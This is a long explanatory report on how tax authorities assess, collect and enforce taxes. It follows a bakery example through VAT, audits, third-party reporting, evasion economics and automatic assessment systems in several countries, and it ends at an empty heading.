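# Automating tax assessment, collection and enforcement

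## What does collecting a tax involve, and who does the work?

Tax administration is the work of establishing what people and firms owe under a state's tax laws and getting them to pay. In most countries a single national tax authority does this for income taxes and most sales taxes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, regularly compares these authorities. Its *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) covers 58 advanced and emerging economies, using 2023 figures that the authorities supplied. On average they collected 22% of gross domestic product and 63% of all government revenue. The largest source was value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that firms charge at each stage of production, at 30% of collections. Personal income tax brought in 26%, corporate income tax 19% and social security contributions 10%.

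Ten years ago, much of this work was still done on paper. An OECD writer who looked back at a 2014 income tax return found eleven pages of forms and several printed certificates. In many countries, a taxpayer now logs in, finds a return that the authority has already filled in, and submits it. Other parts of tax collection have changed far less. The differences are easiest to see by following the tax bill of one small business, such as a bakery with an owner and four employees.

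### Six steps, from registration to enforcement

Before the bakery can pay anything, the authority has to know that it exists. Registration used to mean visiting a tax office, where a clerk checked identity papers, opened a file and issued a taxpayer number. By 2022, according to the OECD, 98% of authorities took registrations online, 35 percentage points more than in 2014. In about three-quarters of jurisdictions, government bodies also share databases such as population and business registers, and some countries register a company for tax when it is founded. Still, 95% of authorities also register people in person, often because staff have to check a physical document. Online registration also does little to find businesses that never come forward. The OECD's *Compliance management* (2025), a chapter of the same survey, describes how Thailand's authority uses software to search e-invoices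 (invoices in a computer-readable format) for businesses that trade without having registered.

The next step is assessment, the official determination of how much tax a person or firm owes. When returns were on paper, the baker filled one in and an official checked the sums, queried anything that looked odd and sent out a bill. Now the baker files electronically, as did close to 90% of personal income taxpayers in 2023, and software does the arithmetic. Software can do more for the bakery's employees, because the authority already has their figures from third-party reporting. This means that someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank, sends in information about the taxpayer's income or sales. Payment companies, online cash registers, other government agencies and foreign tax authorities now supply such data too. With enough data, an authority can send out a pre-filled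 return for the taxpayer to confirm or correct, or issue the assessment without an official deciding the individual case. The baker's own profit is harder to calculate this way, because no single third party sees both the bakery's takings and its costs.

Cashiers and ledger clerks used to handle tax payments. Bank transfers with reference numbers have replaced most of that work, and software credits the money to the right account. Under withholding, an employer, bank or other payer deducts the tax before the money reaches the person taxed. The bakery deducts income tax from four employees' wages each month and sends it to the tax authority, which then deals with one payer instead of four. Of the jurisdictions in the OECD survey, 93% use withholding for wages.

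An audit checks whether a taxpayer's reported figures are true. The traditional auditor came to the bakery, compared the books with invoices and bank statements, and perhaps worked out how many loaves the flour should have made. Now computers usually check returns first. The OECD found that 91% of authorities run electronic checks as part of filing, and a mismatch can trigger a letter or the refusal of a deduction without an auditor's involvement. Audits still take up a large staff. About 60% of them end in changed figures, and the extra tax that auditors assessed in 2023 came to 3.0% of collections, down from 4.0% in 2018. Not all of that reaches the treasury, since some taxpayers contest the assessment and others cannot pay. The figure also leaves out tax that people report correctly because they might be audited. The OECD thinks a longer decline in audit assessments, going back to 2014,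 could be a sign that taxpayers are complying better in the first place. It could equally come from less auditing, and audit's share of staff did fall over the same years.

If the baker disputes the auditor's decision, an official who did not make it typically reviews it, and the baker can then go to a tribunal or a court. To help with the reading, officials at Ireland's tax authority can use a tool called RevAssist, which searches the authority's roughly 1,500 published manuals on tax law and procedure and summarises the relevant passages. They ask it about 2,500 questions a week. The OECD's *Budget and workforce* (2025), another chapter of the survey, gives its accuracy as 97%, so somebody has to catch roughly 75 wrong answers a week. A manual also cannot settle the factual questions people argue about, such as whether the baker's van was for deliveries or for family holidays.

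The last step is enforcing the unpaid debt. Traditionally, a collector wrote, telephoned, visited the premises and finally took money from the debtor's bank account or seized goods for sale. Computers now do much of the work of contacting debtors. Türkiye's tax authority sends text messages to people who are five days late. Japan's uses a model to predict the day and hour at which a debtor is likely to answer the telephone, which the OECD says raised the response rate by 8.6 percentage points. In Belgium, computers also help with seizure. The ARGUS system, described in the OECD's *Collection* (2025), shows an official the debtor's assets on a dashboard and completes the forms for garnishment, an order that makes a third party such as a bank pay the authority instead of the debtor. It also completes the forms for seizing property, though someone still has to collect the goods.

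Unpaid tax was about 2.7 trillion euros at the end of 2023, including interest and penalties. The OECD counts only about 990 billion euros of it as collectable. The rest is in dispute, cannot legally be recovered, or is owed by people who have nothing to seize.

### VAT, and what a false invoice does to it

VAT is the largest tax in the survey, and its weak point is a document. Each firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid to its suppliers (its input credit) and remits the difference.

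Suppose the VAT rate is 20% and a farmer buys nothing taxable. The farmer sells wheat to a miller for 100 euros plus 20 euros of VAT. The miller sells the flour to a baker for 150 euros plus 30 euros of VAT. The baker sells the bread to households for 300 euros plus 60 euros of VAT.

| Firm | Sales before VAT | VAT charged | Input credit | VAT remitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
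| Miller | 150 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Baker | 300 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total remitted | | | | 60 |

The total tax is 20% of the 300 euros that households paid for bread before tax. Households bear all of it because they cannot claim an input credit, but three firms each remit part of it to the tax authority.

Suppose the baker buys a false invoice for 100 euros of flour plus 20 euros of VAT. No flour arrives, but the baker's input credit rises from 30 to 50 euros, and the payment to the authority falls from 30 to 10. The state loses this VAT only if the seller of the invoice doesn't remit the 20 euros printed on it. A fake-invoice firm, which exists mainly to issue invoices for sales that never happened, doesn't remit the VAT and has usually disappeared or run out of assets by the time a collector calls. If the baker paid 5 euros for the invoice, the baker is 15 euros better off and the treasury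 has 40 euros instead of 60. With a false invoice for 200 euros of flour plus 40 euros of VAT, the credit comes to 70 euros against 60 of VAT on sales, and the baker can claim a refund of 10. The false invoice also inflates the bakery's costs, which lowers the tax on its profit.

Israel's tax authority now has to approve larger invoices before the buyer can claim the VAT credit. In 2024, according to the OECD, it identified false invoices worth about 30 billion shekels and closed hundreds of businesses. It estimated the VAT saved at 6 billion shekels. That is a fifth of the invoices' face value, so the estimate seems to assume that nearly all of them would have led to successful claims.

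VAT also leads to larger arrears than withholding does. The OECD found that VAT arrears equal about 23% of a year's VAT collections on average, against 7% for tax that employers withhold. (A few countries with very large arrears raise these averages; the medians are about 10% and 2%.) The OECD attributes the low figure for employers to the fact that they have no right to the money they pass on. But the baker who collects 60 euros of VAT from customers is also holding money meant for the state, so this cannot fully explain the difference. Employees' payslips and tax records also show what the employer withheld, whereas a household that buys a loaf seldom keeps the receipt.

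### The tax gap

The false invoice adds to the tax gap, the difference between the tax legally due and the tax paid on time. So do cash sales that the baker leaves off the books, and tax that is honestly reported but paid a month late. An authority can count the late payment, but it has to estimate the rest because it has no record of income it never found out about.

In the OECD Forum on Tax Administration's *FTA Plenary Statement of Outcomes* (2025), the heads and representatives of 49 tax authorities say that raising 1% more revenue by closing their tax gaps would bring in 150 billion euros. That figure is 1% of their total revenue of about 15 trillion euros, not an estimate of the gap. The 2.7 trillion euros of arrears does not measure the gap either, because it has built up over many years and includes only debts that the authorities know about.

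### The people who do it

The authorities in the OECD survey employed more than 1.7 million people in 2023. The OECD breaks down the work for 37 jurisdictions that could supply figures for both 2014 and 2023.

| Work | Share of staff, 2014 | Share of staff, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, taxpayer services, returns and payments | 31.5% | 30.5% |
| Audit, investigation and other checks | 31.5% | 28.8% |
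| Debt collection | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Disputes | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Everything else, including computer support and personnel | 22.7% | 25.3% |

Over those years, the share of returns filed electronically rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the tax, but the share of staff who handle registration, returns and payments fell by only one point. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the number of staff changed, and clerks who once typed in returns may now be answering questions about the website.

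About 60% of tax authorities had fewer staff in 2023 than in 2014, although 58% of them added staff between 2022 and 2023. The population per full-time employee rose 13.6%, from 2,282 to 2,591, and the labour force per employee rose 15.3%. The OECD rounds both increases to "around 15%".

Use of artificial intelligence (AI) spread quickly in the same period. The OECD reports that 9% of authorities used it in 2016 and 69% in 2023, with another 24% preparing to. Older software, such as electronic filing, is a more likely cause of the rise in population per employee than AI. That ratio had already reached 2,592 in 2019, a year after a survey in which only 30% of authorities reported using AI, and it was no higher in 2023. An OECD commentary nevertheless credits both digital tools and AI with letting fewer staff serve more people. In the 69% figure, an authority with one chatbot counts the same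 as one that selects all its audits by machine learning.

Salaries made up 71.4% of tax administrations' running costs in 2014 and 73.0% in 2023, while computing rose from 12.3% to 13.5%. The cost of collecting 100 euros of revenue fell from about 88 cents to 65, but the OECD warns against reading this as a gain in efficiency, because inflation, economic growth or higher tax rates would lower the figure even if nobody worked differently.

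### A small number of payers

The bakery is a typical taxpayer, but much of the revenue comes from larger ones. Most authorities have a special office or programme for large taxpayers. These programmes cover 2.7% of corporate taxpayers on average, and the OECD found that 43.8% of all net revenue comes through them. In most countries the share is between 30% and 60%. The programmes employ 3.8% of authorities' staff, mostly on audits and similar checks, and account for a third of the extra tax that audits raise.

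That 43.8% includes tax that large firms withhold from their employees' wages, so it overstates what the firms themselves bear. RegFollower (2025), a trade publication, reported from OECD statistics that large multinational groups paid 47.1% of corporate tax in 2022.

Withholding also concentrates payment. According to the OECD, payers in 27 jurisdictions withheld 87.0% of personal income tax at source in 2022 and 78.5% in 2023, but the OECD changed the wording of its question between the two years and advises care with the later figure. Since income tax makes up 26% of collections, either figure suggests that about a fifth of all revenue reaches the authority through withholding, before counting social security contributions. This share overlaps with the share paid by large firms, so the two cannot simply be added.

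Most of the withheld money comes out of wages. In 2023, employees' earnings were the main source of income tax in all 29 countries that the OECD (2025) examined. In most of those countries, though, their share had shrunk since 2011, while the shares from capital and from self-employed people, who have no employer to withhold their tax, had grown.

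## Why is most tax paid without an audit?

The extra tax that auditors assess comes to about 3% of collections, so nearly all tax is paid without an audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS, 2024) projected that people and firms paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. Some pay out of loyalty, or because they think the tax is legitimate. But much of the explanation is that, for most kinds of income, the chance of getting caught evading tax is far higher than the chance of an audit.

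### Evasion as a gamble

In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo described tax evasion as a gamble. A taxpayer chooses how much income to hide, keeps the tax on that income if not audited, and pays the tax plus a penalty if audited. Allingham and Sandmo set the penalty as a percentage of the hidden income. In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki simplified the arithmetic by making it a percentage of the evaded tax.

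Call the taxpayer's true income Y, the hidden part E and the tax rate t. The chance of an audit is p, and the penalty is λ euros for each euro of evaded tax. U stands for the value that the taxpayer puts on a given income after tax. The taxpayer then chooses E to make this sum as large as possible:

(1 − p) × U(Y − tY + tE) + p × U(Y − tY − λtE)

The first half is the outcome without an audit, and the second half is the outcome with one, assuming the auditor finds everything. A taxpayer benefits from hiding at least some income whenever the average return on each euro of tax evaded, 1 − p − pλ, is above zero.

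Suppose the baker hides 10,000 euros of profit, which saves 3,000 euros at a tax rate of 30%. The chance of an audit is 2% and the penalty equals the evaded tax, so λ is 1. The baker has a 98% chance of ending up 3,000 euros better off than an honest baker and a 2% chance of ending up 3,000 euros worse off. The average gain is 2,880 euros, or 96 cents for each euro of tax evaded. At this penalty, the authority would have to audit half of all bakers every year to bring the average gain to zero.

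*Why do people pay taxes?* (Dhami et al., 2007) gives realistic audit probabilities of 1% to 3% and penalties of between half and twice the evaded tax. Even with a 3% chance of audit and a penalty of twice the tax, evading one euro of tax brings an expected gain of 91 cents.

Ordinary caution is too weak to explain why people evade so little tax, though it may put them off a gamble with a good average return. Economists measure this caution with a coefficient that is zero for someone who cares only about the average, and their estimates for real people are mostly in single digits. With a coefficient of 1, the baker in this example would hide the whole 50,000 euros. The coefficient would have to be about 30 for the baker to hide only 15% of the profit. Someone that cautious would give up nearly 8% of their income to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%.

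Dhami et al. propose a psychological explanation, that people exaggerate small probabilities and feel losses more sharply than gains. Sandmo's later review, *An Evasive Topic*, covers other assumptions about taxpayers' preferences that might explain why some people don't evade at all. But these explanations don't easily account for why evasion differs enormously from one kind of income to another, since a person's psychology should affect everything on the tax return.

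### Detection without an auditor

If an employee hides wages, the tax authority can catch it without an audit, because the employer has already reported the wages and a computer compares that figure with the employee's return. The p in the formula is therefore the chance that the authority notices a particular omission, which may depend little on the audit rate. If p is 95% for wages and the penalty equals the evaded tax, each euro of tax evaded costs the employee 90 cents on average. For cash takings, p may still be close to 2%.

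*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Henrik Kleven and four co-authors, describes an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors examined the 2006 returns of a randomly chosen half and left the other half alone. Random choice matters because authorities usually audit suspicious returns, whose errors aren't typical of everyone else's. Evasion was close to zero for income that third parties had reported and above 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties report most income in Denmark, so people hid only about 2% of income overall.

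Kleven and his co-authors found that having self-reported income predicted evasion far better than personal characteristics such as gender, marital status and church membership. This suggests that people with self-reported income, like the self-employed, don't evade more simply because they are less honest or less cautious. In the following year the researchers also sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on income that third parties reported. The 1972 model would predict this if people were already nearly certain to be caught hiding third-party-reported income. The auditors can't have found all the hidden cash, so the true undeclared share of self-reported income was probably higher than they measured. In Italy,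 too, that share may well exceed 40%, according to Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022).

The pattern in the United States is similar. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) groups personal income by how much information the agency gets about it.

| Income | What the IRS receives | Misreporting rate, 2014–2016 | Underreported tax, 2022 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | Reports and withheld tax | 1% | 9 |
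| Interest, dividends, pensions and some benefits | Reports | 6% | 22 |
| Sole traders' profits, farm income, rents and similar | Little or nothing | 55% | 179 |

Partnership income and capital gains, about which the IRS gets some information, account for 71 billion dollars of underreported personal income tax. Sole traders outside farming account for 117 billion, nearly a third of the total.

The IRS produced these figures by applying compliance rates from audits of 2014–2016 returns to the income that people reported for 2022, according to its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024). It also raised the audit results to allow for income that auditors had missed, which the Danish figures don't do, so the 55% and the 40% are not directly comparable. An update was due in autumn 2025, but the 2022 estimate was still the most recent in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS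 Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. Barry Johnson, who used to lead this work at the IRS, argues in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that without the update nobody has a proper baseline for judging the staff cuts of 2025.

Not all misreporting is deliberate. In *Tax Fraud* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the government loses 116 to 304 billion dollars a year to tax fraud. The whole tax gap for 2022, before subtracting late payments, was 696 billion dollars. Some of the difference between the rows of the table may therefore come from honest mistakes. A saver can copy the interest from a bank statement onto the return, while a sole trader has to reconstruct a year's takings and expenses.

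The self-employed declare about half of their income, although the simple model predicts that they would declare none. This is probably in part because the chance of detection rises with the amount hidden. A bakery that is open six days a week and reports no profit invites an audit. A baker who wants a mortgage also needs to show the bank some income. Part of the baker's honesty may also be unrelated to detection.

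### Why employers don't lie for their employees

Third-party reporting works only if the third party tells the truth. An employer and an employee could agree to report half the real wage and share the tax they save. If every pair did this, the wage reports would be worthless because the computer would find no mismatch between them and the employees' tax returns.

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, argue that large firms can't sustain such an agreement. A firm with many employees and complicated production needs accurate records of what it pays and sells, because its managers and accountants work from them. Many people inside the firm therefore see the true figures. Kleven and colleagues point out that any one of them can reveal the fraud to the government, deliberately or by accident.

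False books are harder to keep secret in a firm with more employees. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee has a 2% chance of exposing them in a given year, perhaps after a quarrel over pay or through a careless remark. The chance that at least one employee does so is about 8% in a bakery with four employees and 87% in a firm with 100. The large firm would need all 100 to keep quiet, and it would have to offer a share of the tax savings to people who might ask for more later.

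This argument could also explain why governments collect a larger share of national income in rich countries than in poor ones. As economies develop, more people work in large firms, and more of the tax base is recorded in books that are hard to falsify. The argument is theoretical, though, and rich countries also have more bank accounts and stronger courts, which would help their tax authorities regardless of firm size.

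Wage reporting is least reliable among small employers. Payroll fraud lowers the tax bills of both employer and employee, so both have a reason to hide it. A baker can report paying the minimum wage and pay the rest in cash, and the reported wage will still match the employee's return. An employee whose pension or unemployment benefit depends on recorded wages may object, though perhaps not if they need the money this month. The 1% misreporting rate for wages comes from the United States, where much employment is in large firms. A country where most people work for small businesses shouldn't expect the same result from the same software.

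### Sales to firms and sales to households

Under VAT, buyers and sellers usually want to report different things. A miller selling flour to a baker would like to report small sales, but the baker wants to report large purchases because they bring a larger input credit. If the miller leaves a sale off the books, the baker's claim can expose it. A household that buys a loaf has no input credit to claim, so no claim exposes a baker who leaves that sale out.

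In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) tested whether this paper trail deters evasion, using two randomised experiments among more than 400,000 firms in Chile. Chile's VAT rate is 19% and the tax brings in about half of tax revenue, and estimates of VAT evasion in the years before the study ranged from 12% to 27%, according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials. In the first experiment, the tax authority wrote to 102,031 randomly chosen firms that it was monitoring them and might audit them. A further 18,579 firms got a letter about how well Chileans comply with tax law, and another group got a placebo letter.

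A firm that is evading tax on some of its sales can respond to a warning letter by declaring more of them. If the paper trail has already deterred the firm from evading, it has nothing more to declare. Pomeranz found that the letters had less effect on sales with a paper trail, which are mostly sales to other firms, than on sales to consumers. So the paper trail was deterring evasion before the letters arrived.

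In the second experiment, the authority told a randomly chosen group of suspected evaders, all of them firms, that an audit was coming. Their suppliers then paid more VAT, although the authority had not written to them. This is probably because a firm expecting an audit wants proper invoices for everything it buys, and a supplier who issues an invoice has to declare the sale. Pressure on one firm can therefore spread to others further up the supply chain, but not down to the household at the end.

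The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to give shoppers a reason to check that shops reported their sales. From 2007, shoppers who gave their taxpayer number at the till could get back part of the tax and enter lotteries. They could also check online whether the shop had reported the receipt, and complain if it hadn't. In *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019), Joana Naritomi compared retailers, whose customers could now earn rewards, with wholesalers, who sell mostly to other firms. The programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over four years.

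The government gained less than 21% because retailers also reported higher expenses and the state had to pay for the rewards. Naritomi estimated that tax revenue rose by about 9% after subtracting the rewards. That is still a substantial gain, and it came from shoppers doing work that would otherwise have required inspectors. But a shop can offer a discount to customers who pay in cash and don't ask for a receipt, and a reward worth less than the discount won't persuade them to ask for one.

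### Costs are harder to check

The rise in São Paulo retailers' expenses points to the main limit of third-party reporting. Businesses pay income tax on profit, so a firm that can no longer hide its sales can exaggerate its costs instead.

*Dodging the Taxman* (2017), by Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal, examines notices that Ecuador's tax authority sent to almost 8,000 firms in 2011 and 2012. The authority told the firms that the sales on their past corporate tax returns were lower than the figures it had from third parties. Firms that amended their returns reported more sales, and when the notice gave the third-party figure, they tended to match it. They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of sales.

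At a tax rate of 25%, a firm that admitted to 100,000 dollars of missing sales would owe another 25,000 dollars if its reported costs stayed the same. If it also reported 96,000 dollars of new costs, it would owe only another 1,000 dollars, even though the software had found the missing sales.

The firms probably adjusted their reported costs because the authority couldn't check them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if thousands of firms had left out genuine costs that so nearly matched their missing sales. Some of those costs may have been real, though. A baker who hides half the bread sales might also leave out half the flour, because buying flour for 400 loaves a day and reporting sales of 200 looks suspicious. If the hidden sales were discovered, the baker would be entitled to add the flour back.

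Reports from suppliers would help verify some of these costs. If the miller has to report each sale, a computer can compare the flour purchases the baker claims with the miller's figures. It can check wages in a similar way. Small purchases from market traders, payments to casual workers and the private use of business property leave much weaker records.

### What a computer can check

Software can check an amount reliably when someone other than the taxpayer reports it and has little to gain from reporting it falsely. This is true of pensions, bank interest, dividends and wages from large employers. These are usually taxable in full, with few costs to deduct. It is also true of sales between VAT-registered firms, as long as the buyer is a real business that bought real goods.

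Third parties can report only part of what is needed to tax other income. A payment company can report a shop's card takings but not its cash takings. A broker can report the price an investor sold shares for, but the taxable gain also depends on what the investor paid for them, perhaps years earlier and through another broker. Tenants know how much rent they pay but usually are not asked to report it, and the landlord's taxable profit also depends on repair costs, which the tenant may not know.

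At the bakery, a computer could check the interest on the baker's savings, the card sales and, using the miller's reports, the flour purchases. It could confirm that the wages the baker reported match the employees' returns, but it couldn't rule out extra wages paid in cash. It would also have no record of the loaves that customers bought with cash.

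## How can income tax be assessed without a return?

A computer can assess the income tax of the bakery's four employees fairly easily, because their employer and their banks have already reported most of their income. A tax authority can use those reports to prepare a pre-filled return, or skip the return and send an automatic assessment, a tax bill that software issues on its own. The two can be hard to tell apart, because some countries treat a taxpayer who ignores a pre-filled return as having accepted it.

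*Automatic Tax Filing* (Goodman, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports that 33 of the 38 OECD countries pre-fill at least part of the return and 28 pre-fill income amounts. The OECD found that in 2024, 77% of tax authorities could process a personal income tax return and send out the assessment without human intervention if the return met set criteria.

### How Denmark makes a pre-filled return

Fjord and Schmidt (2023), in *The Digital Transformation of Tax Systems*, trace Denmark's system to the late 1950s, when the finance ministry asked the computer company IBM to help it plan for withholding tax from wages. In the 1960s the state set up a central register of persons to identify every taxpayer uniquely. Withholding began in 1970, and a register of companies and employers followed in 1975.

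The registers matter because the authority has to match each report to the right person. Employers report wages and banks report interest under the person's identity number, so software can combine the reports even if many people share the same name. Pension funds and other bodies report other figures, some of them for deductions.

Next, the software applies the tax rules. Suppose an employee of the bakery earned 30,000 euros in wages and 200 euros in interest, and paid 400 euros in deductible union fees. The taxable income is 29,800 euros. At a flat rate of 30%, the tax is 8,940 euros. If the bakery withheld 9,000 euros during the year, the authority owes the employee 60 euros.

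The authority puts the result online, and the taxpayer has a fixed period to correct it or add to it. A taxpayer who does nothing is treated as having accepted it. Fjord and Schmidt report that 68% of individuals' returns were online in 2004 and 96% in 2009.

Under this arrangement, the law still treated the return as the taxpayer's own statement, although the authority had written it and the taxpayer often couldn't change the figures online. In 2017 Denmark replaced the duty to file a return with a duty to disclose relevant information. Taxpayers are no longer liable for information that an employer or bank should have supplied, as long as that third party is independent of them. Without that condition, the owner of a small company could report a false wage to the authority and then blame the company.

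Fjord and Schmidt still see a problem for taxpayers, who find it hard to check a return made from information they didn't provide, under rules they may not understand.

### South Africa's automatic assessments

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) can assess income tax before a taxpayer files a return. It collects data from employers, banks, medical schemes and retirement funds, and uses it to calculate the tax. If SARS is satisfied with the result, it issues the assessment and notifies the taxpayer by text message or email. SARS's *How does Auto-Assessment work* (2026) says that people who agree with the assessment need do nothing more. SARS pays refunds of 100 rand or more within 72 hours.

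In 2026 SARS sent these assessments between 1 and 12 July. SARS (2026) reported that it had assessed more than 1.9 million people by the end of the first day. Anyone who disagreed could file a return until 23 October, or until January if they were provisional taxpayers, a group that includes many people with business income. But taxpayers can't change the figures that third parties supplied. If an employer has reported the wrong wage, the employee has to persuade the employer to send SARS a correction.

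Malinga (2026) reports in *SARS uses AI to handle 3m taxpayer interactions annually* that SARS had assessed more than six million people this way by the end of November, and nearly 98% had accepted. Acceptance includes not responding, according to a warning from TaxTim, an online tax assistant, reported by IT-Online.

Acceptance rates also depend on when they are measured. SAnews' *Over 5 million taxpayers auto-assessed as 2025 filing season gets underway* (2025) reported a rate of 99.6% on 20 July 2025, the day before the ordinary filing period opened. Scrolla.Africa's *Millions will get a tax SMS from SARS this July* (2026) gave a rate of 98% for that whole season. With 5.8 million assessments, the number of people who made changes would have risen from about 23,000 to about 116,000.

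SARS doesn't offer automatic assessment to people who it knows have rent or other income besides wages and investment income. The six million are therefore mostly people whose tax was easy to calculate.

### Germany's assessments without an official

Most automated tax assessment in Germany still requires a return, but no official has to process it. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, Germany's general law on tax procedure, allows an authority to issue an assessment entirely by machine, using the data it holds and what the taxpayer has declared, provided nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. Section 88(5) allows the authority to use a risk management system to decide which cases need an official. It also requires officials to examine the cases the system flags and a random selection of others. A taxpayer who wants a person to look at an unusual point can explain it in a free-text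 field on the return, which takes the case out of the fully automatic process.

Each German state runs its own tax offices, and the share of cases they process without an official varies. Schlüsselburg, a member of Berlin's parliament, obtained yearly figures from the city's finance department through a set of questions titled *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* (2025). The share of income tax cases in Berlin that no official handled rose from 4.35% in 2016 to 25.34% in 2024. In 2024 it was 33% in the district of Marzahn-Hellersdorf and 20% in Zehlendorf. Zehlendorf is much richer, so its residents probably have more complicated returns.

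New tax laws slow automation. The finance department listed more than 20 since 2016 that had created extra manual work, at least for a while. Some introduced tax breaks for home insulation, research or rented housing, and an official may need to check whether a claimant qualifies.

In Baden-Württemberg, 18% of returns were assessed fully automatically in 2025. The state's finance minister had reportedly said that AI systems were processing these returns. Hoffmann and Weber (2026) asked about this in the state parliament in *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*. The ministry answered that no AI was involved and that the risk management system had not flagged those cases for review by an official. The figures from Berlin and Baden-Württemberg also qualify the OECD's 77%, since they show that an authority can have fully automatic assessment but use it for only a fifth or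 a quarter of its cases.

The risk filter can also select the wrong cases for review. The Sächsischer Rechnungshof (2023), the audit office of Saxony, found that the state's system sent some low-risk cases to staff and settled some high-risk ones automatically. The high-risk cases often involved payments to people abroad. The law requires special evidence of these payments because German authorities don't know the recipients, yet the system was no more likely to flag payments abroad than payments within Germany.

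The state of Hesse has gone further and tried assessing income tax without a return. Its tax office in Kassel sent proposed assessments for 2024 to people for whom it already had complete tax data. Bremische Bürgerschaft's *Die Steuer macht das Amt* (2026), a motion by the opposition Christian Democrats in the state of Bremen, describes the recipients as people who had to file and had missed the deadline. The office counted anyone who didn't object as agreeing. About 75% agreed, according to Hessisches Ministerium der Finanzen's *Gerecht, innovativ und leistungsstark* (2026), a presentation by Hesse's finance ministry. Hesse and four other states planned to reach about 500,000 people in 2026.

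*Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun* (Pappelbaum, 2025) reports that VLH, an association that helps employees with their tax returns, supports the pilot in principle but warns that taxpayers could lose out. The association would have less work if returns disappeared, but its warning is reasonable because a tax office with a complete record of someone's wages may know nothing about their deductible expenses.

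### How many American returns could the IRS fill in?

The United States has no national system of pre-filled returns, so Goodman, Lim, Sacerdote and Whitten simulated one. They took a sample of 358,800 returns for 2019, weighted to represent all 157 million. For each taxpayer, they drew up a return using only the previous year's return and the reports third parties had sent to the IRS. They assumed that the family had stayed the same and that all the reports had arrived in time. Then they compared the result with the return the taxpayer actually filed.

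They measured success in two ways. They first compared the total tax, allowing a difference of up to 100 dollars, and found that 42% of the drafts were correct. They also checked for 22 situations that would make a draft wrong, and 48% of the drafts had none of them. These were the most common of the 22 situations:

| Why the draft would be wrong | Share of all returns |
|---|---|
| Sole trader's income differs from what clients reported | 16.6% |
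| Itemised deductions, such as gifts to charity | 10.9% |
| Wages differ from what the employer reported | 9.2% |
| Pension income differs from what the payer reported | 6.8% |
| Rents or royalties | 6.5% |
| Change in dependants, such as a new baby | 6.2% |
| Tax credit for the care of children or other dependants | 3.8% |
| Change in filing status, such as after a marriage | 3.5% |

More than half of the returns that failed had only one of these problems. A draft could still save these taxpayers work, since they would usually only have to correct one line or add one form. Asking people about their family beforehand would raise the success rate by about five percentage points. It wouldn't help with the sole traders, because their clients report at most what they paid and don't know the traders' costs.

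About a fifth of drafts failed even for the simplest returns, those of single people with no dependants, only wages, an income below 100,000 dollars and no unusual deductions. In most of these cases, the taxpayer had reported a different wage from the employer. Some taxpayers had a good reason, such as tips that the employer hadn't reported, while others had made a mistake or were cheating. In random audits of 2014 returns, auditors corrected the wage in 54% of such mismatches, and in 87% of those corrections they used the employer's figure. So the draft would have been right in nearly half of the mismatches. Goodman and colleagues estimate that allowing for this would raise the success rate in the simplest group from 81% to 86%.

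Among people who filed, the drafts overstated some people's tax by a total of about $245 billion and understated others' by about $262 billion. These errors nearly cancel out, so total revenue might change little if people simply accepted the drafts. But on average the drafts overstated tax at every level of income except the top 3%, where they understated it, so accepting them would shift part of the tax burden from the richest to everyone else.

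The IRS already assesses some people who don't file. Its Automated Substitute for Return programme prepares a return from third-party reports and sends the taxpayer a proposed bill. These returns include no dependants, so a parent who doesn't respond may pay too much. The programme took on 380,349 cases in fiscal year 2019. For tax year 2019, the simulation found 7.9 million people who seemed to have been required to file but hadn't, and just over half of them owed money.

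### Russia's schemes for small businesses

Sole traders are the biggest obstacle in the American simulation, and South Africa excludes most of them from automatic assessment. Russia has two schemes that calculate sole traders' tax without a return.

A 2018 law created the professional income tax for self-employed people without employees. A piano teacher, for example, registers through an app called My Tax and enters each payment from a pupil, and the app issues a receipt. Each month, the tax authority adds up the payments and sends a bill through the app for 4% of payments from individuals and 6% of payments from businesses. Fjord and Schmidt note that the OECD has used the scheme as an example of how much taxpayers can do through an app.

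The second scheme, the automated simplified system, dates from a 2022 law. As enacted, it was open to firms with up to five employees and 60 million roubles of income a year. Cash registers connected to the internet send the firm's sales to the tax authority, and the firm's bank sends its account transactions. The authority works out the tax each month. The firm chooses to pay either 8% of its income or 20% of its income after costs, with a minimum of 3% of income. The owner still has to check how the bank has labelled the transactions, because incoming money could be from a sale or a loan.

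These schemes avoid the difficulty of checking costs mainly by ignoring costs. The piano teacher can't deduct the price of a piano, so she gains nothing by exaggerating it. A firm that pays 8% of its income can't gain from false costs either, and the 3% minimum limits the gain for a firm that pays on its profit. The drawback is that two shops with the same sales can pay the same tax even when one makes far less profit.

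Russia's authoritarian government faces little organised opposition when it orders shops and banks to hand over data, but businesses choose to join the schemes. The low rates are an obvious attraction when ordinary personal income tax starts at 13%. Danish law also compels banks and employers to report, so the basic method doesn't depend on the type of government.

The schemes also depend on someone recording the sale, and households have as little reason to ask for a receipt as they do under VAT. If parents pay a piano teacher in cash and the teacher doesn't record the lesson, the app can't tax the payment.

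### Acceptance and accuracy

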